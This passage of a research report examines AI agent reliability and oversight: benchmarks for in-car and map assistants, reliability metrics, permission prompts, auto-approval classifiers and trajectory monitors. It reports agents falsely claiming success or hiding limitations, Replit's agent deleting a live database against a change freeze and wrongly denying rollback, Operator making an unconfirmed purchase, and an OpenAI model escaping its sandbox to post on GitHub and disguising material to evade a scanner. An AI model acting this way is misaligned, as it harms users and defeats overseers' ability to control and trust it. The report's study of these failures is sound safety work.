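| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the working agent did not use | 74% |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and permissions before work starts | 67% |
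| Fresh check of the environment | Tests a belief against the current facts before the agent acts on it | 43% |
| Stall rule | Stops the run or calls for help when progress ends | 40% |
| Source requirement | Keeps unsourced claims out of memory | 38% |
| Human review | Lets a person veto or escalate | 33% |

These figures do not show how many failures each control would have prevented, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the controls in place. The judge's high share also depends on the assumption that it checks the right evidence.

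In another published run, a system called HyperAgent was repairing a fault in Matplotlib, a plotting library. One agent wrote a test that opened an interactive window, but nobody operated it, and the only output was a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the problem was solved, adding at the end, "The above output is just an example". The planning agent then declared the solution tested and ended the task. A judge that read only the report could easily have made the same mistake, but the test's printed output would have shown that no interactive test had taken place.

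### Why a checkpoint cannot undo an outside effect

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that software can restore. Restoring the state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have followed it again. A fresh attempt might sometimes have gone better by chance, since language models sample their answers, but the study did not test this.

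Rollback may help even less than the figure of 35 suggests when agents act in the outside world, because none of the 95 runs changed a shared or third-party system. In the running example, which is not part of the sample, restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

Rollback can cause new harm. If the travel assistant's software restores a state from before it changed the ferry, the booking stays changed but the assistant has no record of the change and may send the request again. Ordinary software often prevents duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the server can detect a repeat. But a language model writes the request afresh, perhaps with different details, so a key derived from the first version may not match the second.

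A missing reply creates the same danger, because a payment may have gone through even if the confirmation never arrived. Wang and colleagues cite the benchmark UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, adding a key to every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

Two further designs address the problem. In one, software queues outgoing actions and checks them before releasing any. In the other, software records every action it releases and gives a restored agent the recorded result instead of letting it act again. Both depend on software that intercepts an action before its effect leaves the system.

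### How far to trust the origins

A language model produced all of Wang and colleagues' records, so they have no measure of agreement between human annotators. Instead, they compared the step where the model placed each error's origin with the human labels in Who&When, which mark the decisive mistake, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs. The model's origin was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier origin can be right, since a wrong assumption may enter a plan long before an agent acts on it, but an annotator looking for a first cause may also find one too readily.

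The human labels also have problems. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those runs, the test software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. A plain text search found the crashes, so this result does not depend on the annotator.

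Some failures may have no single origin. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators looked for the first mistake in 2,518 runs of software, command-line and science agents. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point and went wrong gradually. An episode record built around one primary fault fits such runs poorly, although it allows for a second, independent fault. The annotator of the 95 runs found a second fault in 34 of them.

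The same audit found harm that would not appear in a study of failed runs. In one run scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room.

### Finding the first mistake

How early errors start depends on the kind of task. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs. In the question-answering tasks, many first errors came at step 1, often because the agent called a tool incorrectly or had no workable search strategy. In simulated customer service, first errors tended to come later, when the agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request. The very early faults in the 95-run study may therefore be partly due to its many question-answering tasks.

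*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also describes planning errors that often arise early and spread, based on more than 3,100 runs of web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. The study is weaker evidence about when errors start, because its language-model judge classified the type of failure but did not locate the first wrong step. The judge was checked against human labels on only 40 runs.

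Judges have trouble locating that step even after a run has ended. In Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, the best of six leading models found it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the command-line runs. The best judge in Fan and colleagues' study scored 65.8%, but their runs were shorter and their score also counted correctly recognising error-free runs. Their judges tended to mark steps as correct too readily, which is dangerous in an overseer.

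Catching a mistake while the agent is working is harder still. Zhao and colleagues showed a monitor only the beginning of each run and asked whether the run was already unrecoverable. Even when the monitor knew the task's main requirements, it recognised only 28.8% of the runs that were. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before the run became unrecoverable.

Rahman and colleagues had more success with a small model they trained to find mistakes. It chose the best of several completed attempts at each task, which raised the success rate on one set of command-line tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. This approach suits code written in a sandbox, where the rejected attempts do no harm, but not a ferry booking, where each attempt would change a real reservation before the model could choose among them.

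## Travel and in-car assistants under test

A traveller who asks an assistant to change a ferry booking will probably make similar requests later, so she needs to know whether it will get them right every time. A single test run cannot show this. Researchers have tested language-model agents on such requests in a simulated car, with a replayed map service, and at a simulated airline desk.

### A simulated car with 58 tools

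Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) developed *CAR-bench*, a test of in-car assistants, at BMW and Augsburg University. A language model plays the driver, with a persona, a goal and instructions to reveal details only when the assistant asks for them. The assistant answers in text and can call 58 tools, of which 29 read information, 27 change something and two do neither. The tools cover the car's own functions, navigation, charging, email, the calendar and the weather.

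The agent must also follow 19 rules. For example, it may not combine high beams with fog lights, and it must check the weather before it opens the sunroof. Code checks compliance with 12 of the rules, and a language model checks compliance with the other seven.

The test has three kinds of task:

- Ordinary requests (100 tasks), which the agent can complete with the tools and information it has.
- Requests the car cannot fulfil (90 tasks), because the researchers removed a tool, one of its settings or part of its output. The agent passes if it tells the driver about the limitation.
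- Ambiguous requests (50 tasks), which the agent should settle from the rules, the driver's stored preferences or the state of the car. It should ask the driver only if several valid options remain.

On ordinary and ambiguous requests, the agent must leave the car in the right final state and look up the required information, without making invalid tool calls or breaking any rules. A wrong change to the car counts as a failure even if the agent reverses it, because a sunroof that opens unexpectedly can distract the driver.

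### A request to clear fogged windows

*TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows two runs of a task that the car cannot fulfil. The driver's windows are fogging up, and he asks the assistant to close them all and then turn on the front defrost. Under the rules, an agent that turns on the front defrost must also set the fan to at least level 2, direct air at the windscreen and switch on the air conditioning, but the tool that sets the fan speed is missing.

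In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed the windows and read the climate settings. The fan was at 0, the air conditioning and defrost were off, and the airflow already included the windscreen. The agent had the information it needed to recognise the problem, but it switched on the defrost and air conditioning anyway. It then told the driver that the windows were closed and both systems were on, which was true, but didn't mention that the fan had been at 0 or that it had no way to raise the fan speed.

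In the other run, the same model had extra written guidance on window defrosting. It closed the windows and read the settings, but told the driver that it could not turn on the defrost because the rule required a fan speed it had no way to set. This run passed. A driver who cannot see the road might prefer partial help to a refusal, but either way needs to know that the assistant can't set the fan.

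Kirmayr and colleagues examined the failures of older models by hand and found that omissions like this were common. In about 70% of GPT-5's failures on requests the car could not fulfil, the agent concealed that information was missing or that it could not perform an action. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, more often falsely claimed success. In one run without a sunshade tool, it moved only the sunroof and then reported that the sunshade was fully open.

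### Success once and success every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent completes in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k, the consistent pass rate, is the share it completes in all k.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs. If it has an 80% chance on every task and its runs are independent, then

pass^k = 0.8^k and pass@k = 1 − 0.2^k.

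An agent could also reach the same 80% by always completing four-fifths of the tasks and always failing the rest. Both measures would then stay at 80%, however many times it attempted each task.

| Attempts | Independent runs: every time | Independent runs: at least once | Fixed hard tasks: every time | Fixed hard tasks: at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 99% | 80% | 80% |
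| 5 | 33% | over 99.9% | 80% | 80% |

The two agents get the same score on a single-run test, but they would be very different to use. If the travel assistant's failures are independent from run to run, its user can never be sure of a ferry change, even after it has made ten correctly. Trying again usually helps, provided the failed attempt did no lasting damage. If the assistant instead fails on a fixed set of hard tasks, trying again is useless, but its user can learn which requests to handle herself, and a company can send those requests to a human.

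Real agents fall between these extremes. On ambiguous requests, GPT-5 succeeded in 46% of single runs. Over three runs, it succeeded at least once on 68% of tasks and every time on 36%, so it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the runs had been independent and every task had had the same 46% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only about 10% of tasks. A GPT-5 agent had a similar mix of results on METR's software tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours.

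The table below compares older models with models from 2026. The overall figures weight the three kinds of task equally. The GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 results come from Wu and colleagues, and the other rows come from Kirmayr and colleagues.

| Model | All kinds: at least once in three runs | All kinds: every time | Ambiguous requests: every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 53% | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 79% | 54% | 36% |
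| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 77% | 58% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 88% | 60% | 39% |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | 83% | 63% | 48% |

None of these models succeeded consistently on even half of the ambiguous requests. Small differences between the two sets of results mean little, because the public version of the test has since grown to 254 tasks, according to *Policy as Code* (2026), and the models' reasoning settings differed.

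### Acting before the request is clear

Kirmayr and colleagues attribute most failures on ambiguous requests to agents acting too soon. In one run, the driver said only "Turn on the fan." GPT-5 looked for a stored preference and found none. Several fan levels were possible, so the rules required it to ask the driver, but it chose level 1 and reported that the fan was on.

About 90% of the GPT-5 failures on ambiguous requests that the researchers examined were of this type. In some of them, the agent asked the driver to choose before it had looked for the answer in the car's own data. The researchers examined only GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 this way, so the explanation is less certain for the newer models. But GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake in one of Wu and colleagues' examples. When a driver asked for the headlights in the dark, the agent turned on the low beams without checking the lights. With extra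 guidance, it checked, found the low beams already on and asked whether the driver wanted the high beams.

GPT-5 often followed a rule in one run and broke it in the next, for example by opening the sunroof without checking the weather. Kirmayr and colleagues see a conflict between completing a request and complying with the rules, and suspect that training contributes to it by rewarding plausible completions more than admissions of failure. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Reasoning before answering reduced logical mistakes and false reports of success, but did not stop models from acting too early.

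Wu and colleagues tried to make the agent more consistent without retraining the model. They gave it short guides, each covering one operation, such as controlling the exterior lights, and had it select the relevant ones before every turn. Between rounds of testing, a second agent compared successful and failed runs and rewrote the guides. With the guides, GPT-5.5 completed 94.5% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 59.9% without them.

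That result overstates the benefit, because the second agent had written the guides from runs of the same tasks. The organisers of a CAR-bench competition tested the method on 30 unseen tasks, using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The consistent pass rate was 70%, compared with 50% for the model alone. The entry won the competition, but the difference was only about six tasks, and the agent still had mixed results on roughly one task in eight.

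Another entry, *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), puts the rules outside the model, in ordinary software that checks each action the model drafts before the agent takes it. A second language model can confirm or discard the less serious warnings, but cannot overrule the fixed checks. Kirmayr and colleagues expect real cars to have such a layer for safety-critical actions, so their scores for an unaided agent don't predict how often a finished product would break a rule. A fixed check can easily require the agent to look up the weather before it opens the sunroof. It has more trouble with a request such as "open the window" when four windows are closed, because every choice may be allowed and only the driver knows which window to open.

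### Routes for real map users

The requests in CAR-bench are invented. *MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses anonymised voice queries to Amap, a large Chinese map and navigation service. Filtering left 100,000 queries covering more than 350 cities, and the researchers tested agents on a balanced sample of 7,098. Some queries are for information, such as the weather or the traffic on a road. Others are for a travel time, a route between two places or a route with conditions, such as driving to the zoo without using highways.

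A live map service returns different results from one hour to the next, which would make comparisons between agents unfair. The researchers therefore recorded the service's results while preparing the correct solutions and replayed them during the test. If an agent makes a slightly different call, the software looks for a recorded result for a similar place name or a nearby location. If it finds none, the call counts as a failure. An agent with a sensible alternative plan could lose marks because the results it needed were never recorded.

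The agents could not ask questions, and the researchers had removed queries too vague to answer without clarification. The test therefore leaves out the hardest problem in CAR-bench.

The researchers scored each stage of the work separately:

- Understanding: whether the agent recognises the kind of request and extracts every place, time and preference.
- Planning: whether it breaks the task into the right steps, with none missing and none superfluous.
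- Tool use: whether it chooses the necessary tools and calls them in the correct format.
- Outcome: whether it delivers a complete answer (the delivery rate), and whether that answer meets all the user's conditions (the final pass rate).

Final pass rates in the main comparison ranged from 54% to 69%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, in a setup where the agent chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. All the models compared, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, so the scores reflect models from that year.

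Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave a complete answer to 84% of the queries but a correct one to only 69%. About 15 users in 100 would therefore have received an answer that looked finished but broke at least one condition. For nearly all the other models, this gap was 16 to 19 percentage points. A driver would notice a missing route immediately but might not notice an unwanted toll road until reaching the toll booth.

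Most of the errors seem to arise after the agent has understood the request. Agents extracted every condition correctly in 87% to 97% of queries, but on average chose only 64% to 85% of the tools in the reference solution. They did worst on routes with user preferences. Agents that wrote a full plan before calling any tools did best on these routes, although seven of the 11 models had a higher overall pass rate when they chose one step at a time.

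Letting the models reason before answering also improved their results by up to six percentage points on a smaller sample, but made them slower and more expensive. Song and colleagues doubt that such agents are practical for a live map service. They don't report how often an agent solved the same query in repeated attempts, so their pass rates don't show whether the failures were random or came from a fixed set of hard queries.

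### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who described the order-fulfilment agent, propose measuring reliability separately from average success. They divide it into four dimensions:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, take similar actions and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness: whether the agent still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or a data format changes.
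- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks constraints, and how much harm it does when it does so.

The final version of their study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. One set of tasks comes from τ-bench, where the agent works as an airline's customer-service representative and changes bookings or issues refunds for simulated customers. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 had errors such as wrong answer keys, so the researchers used the other 26. The second set, GAIA, has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps.

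For outcome consistency, let p̂ be the share of an agent's runs that succeed on one task. The score for that task is

C = (2p̂ − 1)²,

which is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The researchers then average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in four of its five runs on a task scores 0.36, while the agent with the fixed set of hard tasks scores 1. With only five runs, chance also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. If an agent has an 80% chance on every task, its expected score is about 0.49, although the formula gives 0.36 for its true success rate.

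The formula also rewards consistent failure, so an outcome consistency score means little without the accuracy score. In the table of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 17% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the scores of ten of the other 14 agents.

The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. For predictability, the researchers use

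P = 1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the agent's stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that claims 90% confidence and then fails loses 0.81 on that task. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and very little on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

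The apparent size of this difference depends partly on the scale. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness is already above 0.9 for most agents, so further gains there can hardly raise the average. Predictability varies much more, from 0.43 to 0.84. The results for outcome consistency support the researchers' conclusion more directly, since even the newest models didn't improve reliably on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach the same task.

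Deliberate randomness explains only part of the variation. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the models to always choose their most likely output, but small differences in how busy servers carry out the calculations can still change that output. The agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, which matters if one of the actions charges a credit card.

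Rewording a request reduced agents' accuracy more than tool faults did. The researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction with the same meaning, and in separate runs they made tools fail with a probability of 20%. All 15 agents in the tracker's table scored lower on reworded requests than on tool faults. The highest-ranked agent scored 0.84 for rewording and 1.00 for faults, so it lost about a sixth of its accuracy when the wording changed and none when tools failed. Agents can often handle a failed tool by trying again, whereas an agent that misunderstands a request receives no error message. The comparison depends on the disturbances the researchers chose, and a long outage might reduce accuracy more than their brief faults did.

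The results on confidence matter for any agent that is supposed to ask for help when in doubt. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which tasks to check. The researchers therefore measure discrimination, the probability that an agent reports higher confidence on a successful run than on a failed one. Guessing would give 0.5. The agents in the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the newest models improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. The agents also reported their confidence only after finishing, when it would be too late to stop an irreversible booking.

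### Why safety is left out of the average

The safety score combines the frequency and severity of violations:

S = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation).

A language model rates the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the constraints much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

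Rabanser and colleagues report the safety score separately because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% still has a safety score of 0.99. Including a score of 0.99 would raise the overall result of the tracker's highest-ranked agent from 0.87 to 0.90, even though an agent with that score might, once in a hundred tasks, do something like delete a company's production database, as Replit's coding assistant did. They prefer to treat safety as a limit that an agent must meet whatever its other scores. Their tests are too small to show that an agent meets a strict limit, since five runs of 26 airline tasks give only 130 chances to observe a rare violation.

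### What simulated users and replayed services leave out

Mistakes by simulated users can make an agent look less reliable than it is. Kirmayr and colleagues checked every failure in five runs of GPT-5 and found tasks where the simulated driver alone was responsible. These made up 6% of the ordinary requests, 9% of those the car could not fulfil and 8% of the ambiguous ones. Without these mistakes, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all five runs would have been higher by about as many percentage points.

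In other ways, a simulated driver is easier to serve than a real one. It types clear sentences, so the agent never has to deal with road noise or a misheard street name, and it doesn't have to drive while checking what the agent has done. But it has instructions not to correct a wrong action that it did not ask for, whereas a real driver might object as soon as the wrong window opened.

Each CAR-bench task is also independent of the others and has one driver. *VehicleMemBench* (2026) tests assistants that serve several people in the same car and must remember preferences that change over time. Models used the car's tools well when researchers supplied the correct memories, but had much more difficulty when they had to build and search those memories themselves. Assistants in a family car may therefore make errors that a test with one driver and a ready-made list of preferences would miss.

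MobilityBench uses replayed map services, so traffic never gets worse after the agent has chosen a route. The test therefore cannot show whether the agent would notice a new jam and revise its plan. CAR-bench also keeps the time and the car's location fixed during a task, however long the agent takes. In Kirmayr and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 took almost 23 seconds for each model call. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 300 metres in that time, and a task with several dependent steps needs several calls.

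## Permission prompts and monitors for software agents

Mistakes on simulated tasks harm nobody, but in 2025 two agents acted on real data and money without the approval their users expected.

In July, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it. The agent deleted his live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes.

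The freeze and the rule about showing changes were instructions to the agent, and evidently no software outside the agent enforced them. A permission prompt would have prevented the deletion only if it had held back the command until Lemkin answered. A monitor that checked the logs afterwards would have been too late. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced a hard limit instead, an automatic separation between development databases and live ones. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss changes. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of almost any mistake, and this one was already wrong about the rollback.

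The other failure was the $31.43 egg purchase by OpenAI's Operator, described in the Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). The columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it in to grocery services that had his credit cards on file. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he learned from his card app that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus $18.24 in fees and tip. Operator reported the total as $19.68.

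OpenAI had a confirmation rule here, but the model that chose the eggs also decided whether to ask about them. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, in a test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. It failed to ask in the other 8%, so failures like the one with the eggs were to be expected. A more dependable design would have put the prompt in the browser software, which could have blocked any order until Fowler clicked to confirm it. OpenAI did have a control outside the model, called watch mode, which pauses Operator on certain sensitive sites when the user becomes inactive, but it evidently did not cover this purchase.

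### Asking before an action or before the whole task

Before release, OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday requests and counted 13 mistakes. Five were hard to undo or possibly serious, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that asking users for confirmation cuts this risk by about 90%. However, the 92% score measures only how often Operator asked, and users can still approve a mistake when asked.

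Fixed software rules usually trigger a coding agent's permission prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every command and every file change. The agent waits until the user decides. Waiting is safe in most coding work, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user who has to keep answering prompts cannot start a large task and walk away.

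OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for permission less often because it works in a sandbox, a closed area of the computer with limited access to files and the network. It asks only when it needs to reach beyond that area. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 of them, or about one in 14, would have interrupted someone.

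With plan approval, the agent asks for permission at the start of the task. It reads what it needs, writes down what it intends to do and waits. It has changed nothing yet, so the user can take an hour to answer without risk, and one decision covers many steps. The early timing is also useful because half the faults in the 95 failed runs arose in the first fifth of the run.

However, a plan cannot include what the agent finds out later. Fowler could reasonably have approved a plan to compare egg prices on several delivery sites. Approving it would not have prevented the purchase unless software had also stopped the agent from departing from the plan.

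### Do frequent prompts breed automatic consent?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. By comparison, OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99% of the requests it sees. The rejection rate for plans doesn't settle the question either, since users may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

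A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

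This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue from a long session can't explain most of the failure. Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, and others may not have understood the command. They also had no code or data of their own at stake. Anthropic does not say that it varied the number of prompts at random, so the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

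The study therefore supports the claim that people are poor at catching rare dangers in a stream of prompts, and makes it likely that they get worse as the stream goes on. It doesn't show that people would read carefully if the prompts were fewer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the alternative. The independent programmer Simon Willison (2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

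Many users respond to the prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considers most of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's staff had similarly broad rules. Requiring a prompt for every action may therefore leave an office with no effective prompts.

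*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

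The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than this suggests. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing harm was not listed as a separate reason. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of whether anyone is watching for danger. Users can only interrupt what they see, and few will watch a screen throughout the longest turns. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

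The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. But an agent does not always ask when it should, as Operator showed.

### Approval by a second model

Both companies now offer a mode in which another model answers most of the prompts. In Claude Code's version, auto mode, an action goes through up to three checks:

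1. Tools that only read, and commands that the user has allowed by a narrow rule, run at once.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later and restore the old version.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged and makes the final decision.

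The classifier compares the action with what the user asked for. If a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete the shared copies of the code on a server, auto mode should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Similarly, a request to find cheap eggs does not authorise a purchase. The classifier would also have checked the command that deleted Lemkin's database, if that command went through the agent's ordinary tools.

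Codex's version, Auto-review, applies to requests to leave the sandbox. The table combines details from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, OpenAI's *Auto-review* and the study by Trębacz and colleagues.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | These, plus tool results and the agent's visible messages |
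| What happens after a refusal | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way | The same, or the agent asks the user |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Refusals in real use | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed requests |
| Overeager actions missed in tests | 17% of 52 real cases | About 10% of synthetic cases |

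An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The two miss rates come from different tests, so they do not show which system is better. With only 52 cases, Anthropic's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

On its own, auto mode's first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, or 850 in every 10,000. The second stage interrupts people less, reducing those needless blocks to 40, but lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

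The reviewer saves a lot of time. In OpenAI's snapshot, it refused seven of the 720 requests. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720. While the reviewer decides, the agent waits for a machine instead of a person. If the review times out, Codex tells the agent that the delay does not prove the action unsafe.

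In auto mode, people see almost nothing except refusals, so if the reviewer wrongly approves an action, no one gets a chance to object. Anthropic's controlled study suggests that typical users would have caught few of these mistakes. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having both check every command would have blocked 943.

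A careful expert might do much better than these testers. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt closely, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Replit does this for live data by using separate databases.

Results from real use also favour auto mode, though they are less certain. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August.

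### A long-running model and the monitoring of whole sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not predicted.

In one evaluation, the model looked for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. It was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which told participants to post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The sandbox should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one searched for about an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and published its method on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting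 entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other participants' private solutions, and an automatic scanner blocked the attempt. The model then rearranged the blocked material so that the scanner no longer detected it, and openly told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Someone who read the whole record would have seen the evasion at once, but a check that looked only for forbidden content in each action had nothing to flag.

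Steps that each look normal can be harmful in combination. Suppose the travel assistant reads the traveller's passport number to fill in a ferry form, copies it into her trip notes and later shares the notes with her client. Each step is a normal part of planning a trip, and only someone who knows what went into the notes can see that the last one gives away the passport number. A check on single actions judges the action a_{t+1} with little or none of the history τ_t, even though that history can determine whether the action is harmful.

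Repeated attempts also make a dangerous action more likely to get through a check. If a check misses 17% of dangerous actions and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Real attempts at the same goal are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but it explains why both coding agents count refusals and stop after several.

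OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs, which its models had done poorly. It also made sessions easier for users to inspect and added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and decides whether to continue. A false alarm takes up the user's time and delays the task. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less.

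Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gave no percentages. It rated the missed actions as low severity. In one of them, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine. The command timed out before running, so the low rating was partly due to luck. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after access resumed.

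Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that a persuasive excuse cannot affect its decisions. In the scanner case, however, the agent's own comments were the clearest evidence of what it was doing. A classifier that judges only actions and a monitor that reads everything are therefore likely to miss different things, which is a reason to use both.

A sequence monitor can prevent a harmful action only if it is fast enough to check the action before it happens. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes another OpenAI system, which monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered an alert of the highest severity. The system flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but it was too slow to check actions before they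 happened, so it could have reported the deletion of Lemkin's database but not prevented it.

### Matching the control to the action

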